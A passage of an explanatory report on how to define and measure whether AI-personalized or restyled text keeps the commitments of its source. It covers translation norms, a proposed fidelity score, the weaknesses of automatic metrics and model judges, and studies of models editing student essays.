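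A habit of style is harder to judge when it also settles something the source leaves open. Pillière gives several examples from French translations of Raymond Carver, whose stories join actions with "and" and leave readers to work out the connection. In one story, Ralph steps out of the way and a couple get into a car. In the French, he steps aside to let them pass, which gives him a motive. In another, a husband "looks at me and looks away", which could happen once or repeatedly. The translator added "from time to time", which makes it repeated.

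Pillière treats these changes as a loss of Carver's voice. They also change what the text commits to, since the translation adds claims that Carver didn't make. Elsewhere the translator merged two short sentences into one, which changes the rhythm but not the events. Whether that is a loss depends on the norm for that kind of text, since readers of Carver would probably want the rhythm kept, while readers of a drug leaflet would not care.

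*He said, she said* (2003) examines the Spanish verbs that replaced "said" in the dialogue of an English novel. Replacing "said" with a verb of the same force may change only the style, but a verb with a different force changes what the speaker is doing. In a news report, for instance, "admitted" would imply that the speaker had something to hide.

A recognizable style therefore doesn't count against an output, but it doesn't excuse a changed commitment either. This also applies when a model imitates a particular human translator, as in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025). Carver's French translator gave Ralph a motive, and a perfect imitation of that translator would presumably do the same.

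### No output is without a voice

Taivalkoski-Shilov (2019), in *Ethical issues regarding machine(-assisted) translation of literary texts*, argues that every machine translation system has a voice too, though readers usually take it for noise. Kenny and Winters describe an experiment by Korotkova and colleagues in which a system translated the French question "on se lance?" in the styles of three collections of text. It became "let's go" in the style of film subtitles, "are we getting started?" in that of European Parliament debates, and "are we going?" in that of European Union law. None of these is the neutral English version, and "let's go" proposes an action while the other two ask about one.

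When a language offers several ways to express something, a writer has to pick one, and using the most common is still a choice. *Warum* seems neutral beside *weshalb* only because more people write it. Defining neutral wording as whatever is closest to the average of some body of text would also require choosing the texts, and subtitles and statutes have different averages. A language model that receives no style request uses defaults it learned in training. Several models may share those defaults, so agreement among them wouldn't make the wording neutral.

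For this reason, a model's neutral output cannot substitute for the source. Suppose the source says a drug "may have lowered blood pressure slightly", the neutral output says it "lowered blood pressure slightly", and the friendly output says it "might have nudged blood pressure down a bit". An evaluator who compares only the two outputs will conclude that the friendly style introduced a doubt, when the neutral output removed one. If both outputs had dropped the "may", the evaluator would have found nothing wrong.

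## How can fidelity be defined so that it can be measured?

A model's neutral output can't replace the source, so an evaluator has to compare each output with the source itself and turn the comparison into a number. The measure below is new, and nobody has validated it. But its norm comes from translation studies, and evaluators of translations and simplified texts have marked the same kinds of error for years.

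### From a norm to a number

The evaluator first states the norm, which is the set of changes the writer may make. A norm for friendly patient summaries might allow simpler words, a new order and some enthusiasm, but no new claims about the drug. A norm can also allow omissions. QTLaunchPad's *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013) is an early description of MQM, a scheme for marking translation errors by type and severity. It gives the example of a text on Hungarian culture that explains that Hungarians put the family name first. A translator working into Hungarian would leave this out because Hungarian readers already know it, and a reviewer shouldn't count the omission as an error.

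The second step is to list the source's commitments, except those that the norm lets the writer drop. The checklist in *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) provides useful headings: factual claims, qualifications, negation, possibility, frequency, scope and causality. Attribution belongs on the list too. The evaluator should finish the list before reading any output, to avoid the temptation to list only what changed.

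The evaluator then marks each commitment as kept, altered or dropped, and counts any additions that the norm doesn't allow. A commitment can be kept in completely different words. Kaliutau's test is to look for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. Suppose a source says that a mineral holds "roughly 1.5 percent" water and the rewrite says "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the source could still be right, but the rewrite would be false. This test finds strengthened claims. To find weakened claims, the evaluator can look for a situation that the source rules out and the rewrite permits.

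Fidelity, F, is the share of commitments that survive, with a penalty for additions:

F = kept ÷ (source commitments + disallowed additions)

The score lies between 0 and 1. Because the denominator includes additions, an output that keeps all six of a source's commitments but invents ten more claims scores 6/16 instead of 1. An altered commitment counts only once, so changing "may cut" to "cuts" is one alteration, and the evaluator doesn't also count the new certainty as an addition.

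The last step compares two outputs that the same model produced from the same source, under the same norm:

Cost of personalization = F(neutral output) − F(styled output)

The fidelity loss is positive when the styled output kept less of the source than the neutral one, and negative when it kept more. Models give different outputs on different runs, so a real evaluation would average the loss over many sources and probably several runs of each.

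A high F doesn't show that the model did what the user wanted. An output that copies the source word for word scores 1, so the evaluator must check separately whether the style changed.

### Two warm versions of one finding

Suppose the source sentence is "The authors report that the drug may cut relapses in adults by roughly 12%." It contains six commitments, and two equally warm versions can differ greatly in how well they preserve them.

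| Commitment | In the source | "Great news! This drug cuts relapses by 12%." | "Great news! The authors say this drug could cut relapses in adults by around 12%." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of effect | "cut relapses" | kept | kept |
| Possibility | "may" | altered | kept |
| Approximation | "roughly" | dropped | kept |
| Figure | "12%" | kept | kept |
| Scope | "in adults" | dropped | kept |
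| Attribution | "The authors report" | dropped | kept |

The shorter version keeps two commitments and adds an evaluation by calling the finding great news, which the source never does. Its fidelity, F, is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29. If the norm allows enthusiasm, the added evaluation doesn't count and F rises to 2/6, or about 0.33. The longer version scores 6/7 under the strict norm and 6/6 under the norm that allows enthusiasm.

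Both versions have the same cheerful opening, so warmth can't explain why one of them lost four commitments. Even under the strict norm, a model could be warm and still score 1 by opening with "Thanks for asking!", which is friendly but adds no claim about the drug.

Suppose the model's neutral output is "The authors report that the drug may cut relapses in adults by 12%." It drops "roughly", so it scores 5/6. If the norm allows enthusiasm, the short version's fidelity loss is 5/6 − 2/6 = 0.5. The long version's is 5/6 − 6/6, or about −0.17, because it keeps "roughly".

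### When the closer wording is less faithful

In Carlo Collodi's *Pinocchio*, Pinocchio goes into the sea as a donkey and comes out as a wooden puppet. When the donkey's owner asks how this happened, Pinocchio answers, "Sarà l'effetto dell'acqua del mare." *Sarà* literally means "it will be", but Italian speakers also use the future tense to guess about the present or past, as Pinocchio does here.

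A table in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* shows two human translations of the line alongside the plain outputs of three small models from 2024. One translator wrote "The salt water must have done it", and the other "It must have been the effect of sea-water." All three models wrote "It will be the effect of the sea water."

"Must have" keeps the inference, while "it will be" reads like a prediction about something that has already happened. Few readers would take "will" as a guess here, as they would in "that'll be the postman". A freer translation can therefore be more faithful than a literal one. The first human version is the freest of the five, since it turns "the effect of" into "have done it", but it keeps a commitment that the word-for-word version loses.

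Under MQM, a translation can also be inaccurate because it follows the source too closely. The W3C page *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* has a 2018 draft list of more than 100 issue types, including "overly literal". The example given for that type is a Hungarian idiom for feeling overwhelmed that a translator rendered as "Are your snow boots full?"

### How the count relates to existing error types

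W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of definitions, describes accuracy as reflecting the source's meaning with nothing added, deleted or changed, except where the translation specifications allow it. The specifications serve as the norm, and three of MQM's accuracy errors correspond to the marks used in F. An altered commitment is a mistranslation, a dropped one is an omission, and a disallowed extra is an addition. MQM also has narrower error types. A number error occurs when, for example, a part is 124 mm long in the source and 135 mm long in the translation. Over-translation makes the text more specific than its source, for instance by translating "boy" with a word that applies only to young boys.

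MQM treats style as a separate dimension, so an evaluator can score it apart from accuracy. For example, a light-hearted advertising campaign that becomes heavy and serious in translation has a style error. However, the 2018 draft draws this boundary inconsistently. It places the choice between formal and informal pronouns under accuracy, and it lists register, the general level of formality, under style in one entry and under fluency in another.

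Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* that accuracy in MQM means correspondence with the source, not factual correctness. The same is true of F.

*Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) divides errors in simplified sentences into three types. Insertion adds information, as when "I went on a trip last week" becomes "I went on a trip to Alaska last week." Deletion removes information, and substitution changes it, as when a shelter with 100 cats becomes one with 200. These are, in order, the disallowed additions, dropped commitments and altered commitments in the fidelity count. Pauli and colleagues later planted errors of the same three types in their test sentences.

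Devaraj and colleagues connect insertions to precision, the share of the output's content that comes from the source, and deletions to recall, the share of the source's content that the output keeps. F combines the two in a single number, which is convenient but doesn't show whether an output omits claims or adds new ones. An evaluator should therefore publish the three counts along with F.

A newer taxonomy, *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), also compares the facts in a source with those in its simplified version. It distinguishes statements that contradict the source from those that contradict general knowledge. F doesn't check outputs against general knowledge, because even a true addition counts against an output if the norm forbids additions.

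Some losses are hard to assign to one type. Deleting "may" from a sentence changes its claim, so one evaluator might record a deletion and another a substitution. Both would get the same F, since F depends only on whether the commitment survived.

The main practical difference between MQM and F is that MQM starts from the translation, while F starts from a list of what should be in it. An MQM evaluator reads the translation, marks its errors and assigns penalty points, and the basic score is 100 minus the number of points per 100 words. An evaluator could easily overlook a missing "in adults" while reading a fluent translation, but not while working through a list that includes it.

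Professional simplification shows why evaluators need a norm for what must be kept before they count what was lost. Devaraj and colleagues had annotators examine sentences from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professional editors had rewritten for different reading levels. In the test set, which used the simplest level, about 84% of the sentences had lost some information, and 43% had lost the main idea of the original sentence. Most of this work would fail a norm that required every detail to be kept, although leaving things out was part of the editors' job. Some of the missing information had only moved to a neighbouring sentence, so an evaluator should search the whole output before marking a commitment as dropped.

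### Losses of unequal weight

F treats all commitments as equally important, but they rarely are. Devaraj and colleagues discuss a simplified sentence that left out the titles of two Curtis Mayfield songs, an omission that mattered little. They also discuss a sentence from a licence that allowed people to add short cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplification left out that phrase, so it appeared to allow the same additions to the unmodified version, which the licence implicitly forbade.

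A rewrite of the drug sentence can even reverse the finding and still score high. "The authors report that the drug may *raise* relapses in adults by roughly 12%" keeps five of the six commitments, so it scores 0.83, well above the "Great news!" version.

The obvious remedy is to give each commitment and each disallowed addition a weight, and to add up the weights where the plain formula counts items. MQM does something similar, since evaluators can give each error type a weight and multiply it by the severity of the error. Lommel and colleagues give default severity multipliers of 0 for neutral changes, 1 for minor errors, 5 for major ones and 25 for critical ones, which make the whole text unfit for its purpose or risk serious harm.

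Suppose the direction of the effect has a weight of 25 and the other five commitments have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 30. The reversed sentence now scores 5/30, or 0.17, which seems right. But if the norm allows enthusiasm, the score of the "Great news!" version rises from 0.33 to 26/30, or 0.87, even though it presents a tentative finding about adults as an established fact about everyone. Its score is this high because it keeps the direction of the effect.

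The right weights also depend on the reader. A parent reading about treatment for a child needs the qualifier "in adults" more than "roughly". Equal weights are crude, but they prevent an evaluator from choosing weights afterwards that favour a particular system. It may be better to keep equal weights and name in advance any commitment whose loss fails the output regardless of its score. Many MQM-based systems have a similar rule, under which one critical error fails the output.

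### Disagreement about what goes on the list

Two careful people can divide the same sentence into different numbers of commitments. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", which could be one commitment or three (the medal, the event and the year). If a rewrite gets only the year wrong, F is 0 under the first division and 2/3 under the second. The paper also cites figures showing that one automatic method divides biographies into an average of 20.2 claims each and another into 32.9.

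Detailed instructions don't necessarily solve this. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, revised their guidelines several times and still found that people and models disagreed about how finely to divide German administrative documents, especially conditions and phrases joined by "and". It isn't obvious, for example, whether "The dog was brown and very tall" states one fact or two. Only three of the documents had two human annotators, so the study is weak evidence about people in general.

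In the drug example, an evaluator could reasonably treat "roughly 12%" as a single commitment, which would leave five items on the list. If enthusiasm is allowed, the "Great news!" version would then score 1/5 and the neutral output 4/5, so personalization would lower the score by 0.6 instead of the 0.5 found with the longer list. Using one list for both outputs keeps such differences fairly small here, but two evaluators may still disagree on which output is better, because the outputs may lose different things.

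A related problem is that a phrase such as "the authors report" both attributes a claim and signals that the writer isn't vouching for it. Belem and colleagues count attribution among the markers of certainty, along with hedges and verbs such as "suggest". Someone who followed them might merge the possibility and the attribution into one commitment about the claim's certainty.

People also disagree about whether a rewrite preserves a commitment. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts expressed more certainty, alpha was only about 0.25. Pauli and colleagues got 0.77 for judgments of content preservation, but many of their test sentences contained deliberate errors. Devaraj and colleagues got 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions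 and 0.20 for substitutions. They suggest the last figure may be so low because most sentences had no substitutions.

Trained translation evaluators have similar trouble. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared separate rounds of human MQM annotation using F1, an overlap score that runs from 0 to 1. F1 was 0.51 for error location alone. When the error type also had to match, it fell to 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.36 for omissions and 0.26 for additions. These evaluators had to find the errors themselves in long passages. A list of commitments should make omissions easier to find, but nobody has tested that here.

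Agreement can be much higher when people start from the same draft. In *VISTA* (2025), annotators edited lists of claims that a program had extracted from an assistant's replies, and their edited lists overlapped with an average F1 of 0.86. Starting from the same claims presumably accounts for some of that agreement. The approach is still useful for measuring fidelity, because evaluators can settle on one list of claims for each source and check every output against it.

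People who work from a shared draft can also keep its mistakes. In the experiments in *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), a second person revised existing error marks, which raised agreement between separate groups of annotators. The revisers usually changed or deleted false marks that the researchers had planted, but kept them more often than the researchers had expected. So at least one person should write a list of commitments without seeing the draft.

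Lommel and colleagues think that some disagreement is inevitable because language is ambiguous, and that a score for a single sentence is too unreliable to be meaningful. They cite earlier evidence that translation scores become reasonably stable only with samples of more than 200 sentences. The fractions for the drug sentence therefore only illustrate the arithmetic. A larger sample would even out accidental differences between evaluators, but it would not correct a consistent habit such as ignoring attributions.

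### Effects that resist listing

In the second sentence of his answer, Pinocchio says that the sea plays tricks like this. One could list four commitments for the whole answer: he is guessing, the seawater is the cause, the sea often does such things, and they are tricks. The translator who wrote "The sea plays funny tricks" kept all four. The other wrote "The sea makes extraordinary changes", which omits that they are tricks and scores 3/4. The model Gemma 2 9B wrote "The sea plays these tricks" but omitted that he is guessing, so it also scores 3/4.

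The tie is hard to interpret because the two losses are different. The model changed how sure Pinocchio sounds. The translator made a cheeky answer sound like a remark about chemistry, and it is debatable whether cheekiness is a commitment. An evaluator could add "he is joking" to the list, but would then have to decide whether a partly preserved joke counts as kept.

Some effects depend on what readers associate with a detail. The W3C MQM Community Group describes a story in which a character sees people dressed in black and thinks of a funeral. An exact translation for a culture where people wear black to weddings keeps every stated fact, but readers won't understand why the character thinks of a funeral. MQM classifies this as a problem of suitability for the audience rather than accuracy. F wouldn't reflect this problem either, unless somebody had listed the association beforehand.

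Other effects, such as the flat rhythm of Raymond Carver's stories, don't belong to any single sentence. Adding "the rhythm is flat" as one more item would give it the same weight as "a character gets into a car." For fiction and poetry, F can cover what happens and who says what, but readers who know both texts have to judge the rest.

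## Do the usual automatic measures notice a change of meaning?

Checking a source's commitments one by one is slow, so most researchers who restyle text rely on automatic scores. According to Pauli and colleagues, the most common scores measure how similar a rewrite is to its source, either in its words or in a numerical representation of its meaning. But changing the style is supposed to reduce that similarity, so a low score may only mean that the style changed as the user asked.

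### Shared words and similar embeddings

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many of an output's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference text. It also penalizes outputs that are too short. The reference was meant to be a human translation, but researchers who change a text's style seldom have a human rewrite to compare with, so they often use the source text instead.

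The earlier drug sentence was "The authors report that the drug may cut relapses in adults by roughly 12%." A rewrite that only replaces "cut" with "raise" reverses the finding, but 13 of its 14 words and 11 of its 13 word pairs match the source. The faithful warm version, "Great news! The authors say this drug could cut relapses in adults by around 12%," shares only 9 of its 15 words and 5 of its 14 pairs with the source. BLEU therefore scores the reversed version far higher than the faithful one. METEOR, a related measure, also gives credit for synonyms and word stems, which would probably narrow the gap.

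Embeddings are lists of numbers that a model computes for words or sentences, with similar lists for words or sentences that are used in similar ways. BERTScore uses embeddings to pair each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, then averages the similarities. A simpler method computes one embedding for each sentence and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Both methods can give a high score when "roughly" replaces "around", which barely changes the meaning. But they can also give a high score when "raise" replaces "cut", because the two words occur in similar contexts and one changed word has little effect on a score that covers a whole sentence. BLEURT starts from the same kind of model as BERTScore but adds training on human ratings.

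None of these scores has a natural threshold above which a rewrite reliably keeps the original meaning, and researchers who study rewriting have drawn opposite conclusions from similar embedding scores.

### Questions and trained translation scores

QuestEval, which comes from research on summaries, generates questions, has a model answer them from the source and from the output, and compares the answers. This is closer to checking commitments, but it can only find a change that affects the answer to one of its questions. If the question is "What does the drug cut?", the answer is "relapses" whether or not the rewrite has dropped "may", "roughly" and "in adults".

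The usual automatic measure for translation is COMET, a family of models trained to predict human ratings of quality. The standard version uses the source, the translation and a reference translation, while COMET-KIWI works without the reference. Trained measures agree with human ratings better than word-overlap measures such as BLEU do, but *BLEU Meets COMET* (Glushkova, Zerva and Martins, 2023) points out that trained measures can miss wrong numbers and names. BLEU is more sensitive to these errors because the wrong word doesn't match the reference.

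*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) altered single words in translations and used COMET to score the results against a pool of other translations. Changing a number or a name lowered the COMET score much less than changing a random noun, but lowered the BLEU score more. COMET became more sensitive when the pool contained better translations, but the gap between nouns and numbers remained.

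*The Inside Story* (2023) suggests a reason. COMET encodes each sentence separately, so "12" in one sentence and "21" in another may get similar encodings because both are numbers. A model that reads the two sentences together can align them and find the mismatch. This explanation is a hypothesis and may not apply to every model in the family.

Newer trained measures do much better on such errors. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a measure that scores translations and marks the location and severity of errors. It flagged the vast majority of planted errors, and on Chinese-to-English translations, a wrong number, a wrong name or a false negation typically lowered the score by around 20 points. The planted errors also included added text and words that a model had filled in, but removing a "may" was not one of the categories.

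COMET gives one score for overall quality, so even if it detected every wrong number, a drop could come from an awkward sentence as well as from a lost commitment. The standard version may also penalize a personalized translation just because the reference is in another style. COMET-KIWI doesn't use a reference, but its score still combines accuracy with fluency.

### The same measures on harder data

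Researchers usually validate such measures by checking how well their scores correlate with human ratings, which is called meta-evaluation. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Pauli and colleagues tested eight measures of content preservation: the six rewriting measures described above, a Llama 3 model that rated each rewrite from 1 to 5, and a new score of their own.

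They began with five existing datasets of system-written rewrites, which covered sentiment, formality, inappropriate arguments, simplification and medical text for lay readers. The similarity measures did well on these. BERTScore had the highest average correlation with human ratings of content, at 0.69, compared with 0.64 for the Llama judge. Comparing a rewrite with the source also worked better than comparing it with a human reference. On the formality data, for example, BERTScore's correlation was 0.80 with the source and 0.51 with the reference, presumably because there are many good ways to make a sentence formal and the reference is only one of them.

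Pauli and colleagues suspected that the data were too easy. In one set of simplified sentences, human ratings of style and content had a correlation of 0.71, so outputs tended to succeed or fail at both. If the successful outputs also stayed close to the source, a measure of closeness would seem to measure content. On human-written rewrites, BERTScore's average fell to 0.45, and the Llama judge scored highest, at 0.59.

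Pauli and colleagues built a new test set of 500 rewrites that separates closeness to the source from correctness. Each source sentence has one rewrite that changes the style a lot but keeps the content, and another that changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording but contains a deliberate error. The six tasks were to make text more positive, less toxic, catchier, more polite, more persuasive or more formal. The team wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand and generated the rest with GPT-4o-mini, and three people rated each one.

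| Measure | Average correlation on existing system rewrites | Correlation on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| METEOR | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Sentence embeddings (cosine) | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Likelihood score (8B model) | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The new correlations for METEOR and for sentence embeddings are not significantly different from zero. BLEU's correlation is negative, so it tended to give higher scores to the rewrites that people considered worse.

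The headline "President of China lunches with Brazilian President" shows how this happens. All six of its different words appear in the wrong version, about the Brazilian first lady, but only three ("of", "China" and "Brazilian") appear in the version meant to preserve the content. On the 50 sentiment rewrites in the test set, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was −0.82.

Pauli and colleagues built the test set to have this effect, so it can't show how often similarity scores mislead on ordinary rewrites. It does show that the scores' earlier success didn't depend on detecting errors. The hard case also matters for personalization, because a model's neutral output will often be closer to the source than its styled output. An evaluator who compared the two by BERTScore could then conclude that personalization had changed the meaning, even if the styled version had kept every commitment.

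A 2025 study by another group was more favorable to automatic measures, finding them effective both alone and in combination for sentiment transfer and detoxification in English, Hindi and Bengali. It also relied on correlation with human ratings, which depends heavily on the errors in the data. In Pauli and colleagues' sentiment results, for example, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.53 on existing rewrites of reviews and −0.38 on the new rewrites of headlines. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a similarity score may still be useful for ranking systems whose good outputs all stay close to the source.

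*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (2026), which tests measures for personalized rewriting in ten languages, also warns against relying on correlation. It calibrates each measure to predict the human ratings, then compares the predictions with those of a baseline that always guesses the average rating. A measure that can't beat this baseline isn't useful for judging an individual text. The ratings separate factual accuracy from leakage, which is unnecessary content that a rewrite takes from the user's writing samples. Comparing the rewrite only with the source could reveal such an addition but not where it came from.

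### Scoring each word by its likelihood

The new score that Pauli and colleagues propose takes the requested style into account. It relies on the fact that a language model can assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text that already exists. The content score is

C = (1/n) × Σ log max(pᵢ(style), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat))

The rewrite has n tokens, and i is the position of each one. The model calculates the probability of token i from the source, an instruction and the part of the rewrite before that token. It does this three times, with instructions to rewrite the sentence in the requested style, to paraphrase it, and to repeat it. The formula keeps the highest of the three probabilities, because a token is harmless if any of these tasks would explain it. The logarithm makes very unlikely tokens count heavily, and dividing the sum by n gives the average. The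 best possible score is 0, and all others are negative.

In an invented example, a rewrite has 11 tokens, and the highest probability each token gets under any of the three instructions is 0.9. The rewrite's score is about −0.11. If one token, such as the "first" in "first lady", instead has a probability of only 0.001 under all three, the score drops to about −0.72. A cheerful word in a positive rewrite wouldn't cause such a drop if the style instruction made it likely.

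With an eight-billion-parameter (8B) model, the score had a correlation of 0.57 on the new test set, well above that of any similarity measure. With a 3B model, the correlation was 0.47. On the sentiment rewrites, neither version's correlation differed significantly from zero.

The method can miss changes to hedges because it treats a token as harmless if the scoring model would probably have written it too. Belem and colleagues found that models often change a sentence's certainty even when they only paraphrase it. A scoring model that does this would give "causes" a high probability where the source says "may cause", so the method would miss the change. Omissions are also hard to detect this way, because a missing "in adults" leaves no token to receive a low probability.

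The Llama judge did better still, at 0.82, but its size is unclear. The results section of the February 2025 text calls it a 70B model, while the appendix names an 8B one. In the published version, *Mind the Style Gap*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) report that their score agrees with people more closely than a prompted judge of similar size does. This suggests that the 0.82 came from the larger model.

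### One changed word in front of a model judge

A model judge can take the requested style into account because its prompt names the style. But the deliberate errors in Pauli and colleagues' test set, such as swapped or missing key information, were often easy to notice. In November 2026, Kaliutau tested judges on smaller changes.

He took 80 short passages and planted one change in each. Forty changes affected certainty, 29 frequency or quantity (such as "some streams" becoming "all streams"), and 11 precision. The judges saw each change in three conditions. In the first, the rest of the passage was identical to the source. In the second, Gemma 4 31B had reworded everything except the altered sentence. The third used the same rewrites and added a checklist to the judges' prompt.

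In every condition, the judge also received the full source and had to answer whether the altered passage preserved its meaning. The right answer was always no. The table shows how often each judge wrongly answered yes, out of its usable answers.

| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding prose reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
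| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

Among passages with usable answers in both conditions, rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 percentage points for GLM and by 60.0 for DeepSeek, with the other two judges in between. The checklist lowered them by 24.0 to 76.0 points. No passage moved in the opposite direction in either comparison.

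A judge could notice the change and still approve the passage. One altered version replaced "often" with "always" in a claim about how frequently people mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected it when this was the only change. When the surrounding prose was different too, DeepSeek mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but approved the passage. With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of the frequency change.

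This suggests that the checklist works partly by setting a stricter standard for what counts as the same meaning. The basic prompt asks only whether a candidate preserves the source's meaning, which a judge could reasonably take to mean the gist. The checklist names the kinds of commitment to compare and tells the judge to reject changed certainty "even if the overall topic and gist match". Kaliutau didn't test these two parts separately, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

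The size of the effects is less certain than their direction. One annotator chose the test cases, and one model, Gemma, wrote all the rewrites. Gemma was also one of the judges and approved more altered passages than any other judge, though it was already lenient when nothing had been reworded. Five of the eight comparisons did not meet standards Kaliutau had set in advance, mainly because too many answers were missing. However, those answers could not have changed the direction of any effect.

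A separate review of 24 rewrites found a possible further change of meaning in 20 of them. This makes the judges' approvals look worse, since the passages they approved often had more than one fault. It also makes the checklist result harder to interpret, because a judge could have rejected a passage for one of the other faults and missed the planted one.

The audit also included no fully reworded passages that kept every commitment. Its acceptable examples differed from the source only in their heading. A judge that rejected every extensively reworded passage would therefore have done very well in the checklist condition, and these results don't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. GLM with the checklist rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed.

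*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has a design that could help test whether automatic measures notice a change of meaning. It pairs edits that change a claim's scope or remove a hedge with edits that change only the surface form. A good judge should react to the first kind and ignore the second. The edits are to single sentences, so extensive rewriting of a whole passage would still need a separate test.

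### What can support a claim that content was preserved

A high BLEU, BERTScore or cosine value isn't enough to support the claim, because the "raise" version of the drug sentence would also score well. A measure such as xCOMET can support a narrower claim about numbers, names and negation in translations. For the full range of commitments, the best-supported automatic option is a model judge given the source, the requested style and an explicit checklist.

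Even then, the evaluator should first test the judge on texts like those in the study. The evaluator should plant known changes of meaning in some styled outputs, mix in others that a person has confirmed as faithful, and report how often the judge gets each kind wrong. Results from small open models on 80 passages don't establish the error rate of a different judge on other texts, such as translated medical leaflets.

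The error rate matters because a judge that misses changes of meaning can hide errors introduced by personalization. DeepSeek without the checklist caught about 84% of planted changes when the rest of the passage was untouched, but only 22% when it was reworded. Suppose a model's neutral outputs alter 10 commitments with little rewording, and its styled outputs alter 20 with a lot of rewording. At DeepSeek's rates, the judge would report about 8 changes in the neutral outputs and 4 in the styled ones, so the styled outputs would look more faithful even though they had twice as many errors. This bias would affect any study whose judge misses more changes in heavily reworded text.

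Human checks also need a stated standard. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) had four language-technology researchers judge whether rewritten scientific claims kept the same meaning, with the changed words highlighted. One of them reported a change in 4.7% of judgments and another in 32.7%. They judged different claims, which may explain some of the spread. But when two people judged the same claim, as happened for 109 claims, they disagreed about a fifth of the time. A paper that reports that annotators found the meaning preserved should therefore also give the question they were asked and how often they agreed.

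## Does a model keep the meaning when asked only to change the style?

In the late 2010s, researchers trained neural networks to restyle text using unpaired collections of sentences, such as positive and negative restaurant reviews, and had them turn one kind into the other. They usually had no correct answers to compare the results with, so they checked separately whether a classifier recognized the requested style, whether enough of the content survived, and whether the sentence was fluent.

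Reviews were a poor choice for this test. Suppose a system has to make "The soup was cold and we waited an hour" positive, and it writes "The soup was hot and we waited a minute." A classifier would call the new sentence positive, the English is fluent, and six of its nine words come from the original, so it would score well. But it contradicts the reviewer about both the soup and the wait. The system had little choice, because those two complaints are all that make the review negative. Researchers who treated sentiment as a style were in effect defining content as the topic of a sentence, so a high score showed that a system could change an opinion while keeping the topic.

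People who ask a model to polish an essay or a story expect it to keep their opinions. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether the meaning stays the same after such edits.

### Edits to student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a first draft after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to three models (gpt-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

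Their five requests were to make general revisions, make minimal edits, correct grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas. The last two require new content, so the first three are more relevant here.

One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In its grammar edit, Claude made several changes that did not correct the grammar. It reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, so the student's reason now supports the opposite conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps", added that the transition will last until production costs fall, and ended by looking forward to the technology's advantages.

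Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. When asked for a general revision, gpt-5-mini replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. It also added a recommendation, calling continued investment and deployment "the responsible course". The revision still favors self-driving cars, but it is more one-sided than the original. A request for a general revision arguably allows some of this, but a request to fix the grammar does not.

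Abdulhai and colleagues computed embeddings of each draft and plotted them in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a part of the plot that contained no human essays. In their general revisions, the models also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative words, while the students' use of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%. The models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns of all kinds. Some of these changes affect only the tone, but removing a phrase like "in my experience" also removes information about where a claim comes from.

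Abdulhai and colleagues stress that the shifts were large even when they asked for minimal edits. But the prompt for that condition was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits the length but not the amount of rewording, so a model that reworded every sentence was following the prompt.

The expert feedback makes the grammar condition harder to interpret too, because it covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A model given this feedback and asked to fix the grammar could reasonably act on both. When Abdulhai and colleagues left the feedback out, grammar edits moved the essays much less than rewrites that were supposed to be minimal. The average shift on their plots was 0.039 for Gemini's grammar edits and 0.347 for its rewrites. For gpt-5-mini, the figures were 0.051 and 0.240. With a different embedding model, adding the feedback roughly tripled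 the shift from these two models' grammar edits.

So these models stayed fairly close to the original when they received only a narrow request. The feedback might explain the sentence about production costs in Claude's edit, but it can hardly explain the reversed comparison, which looks like a mistake. The essays show that such mistakes happen, but a handful of examples and a plot aren't enough to tell how often.

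### People who let the model write

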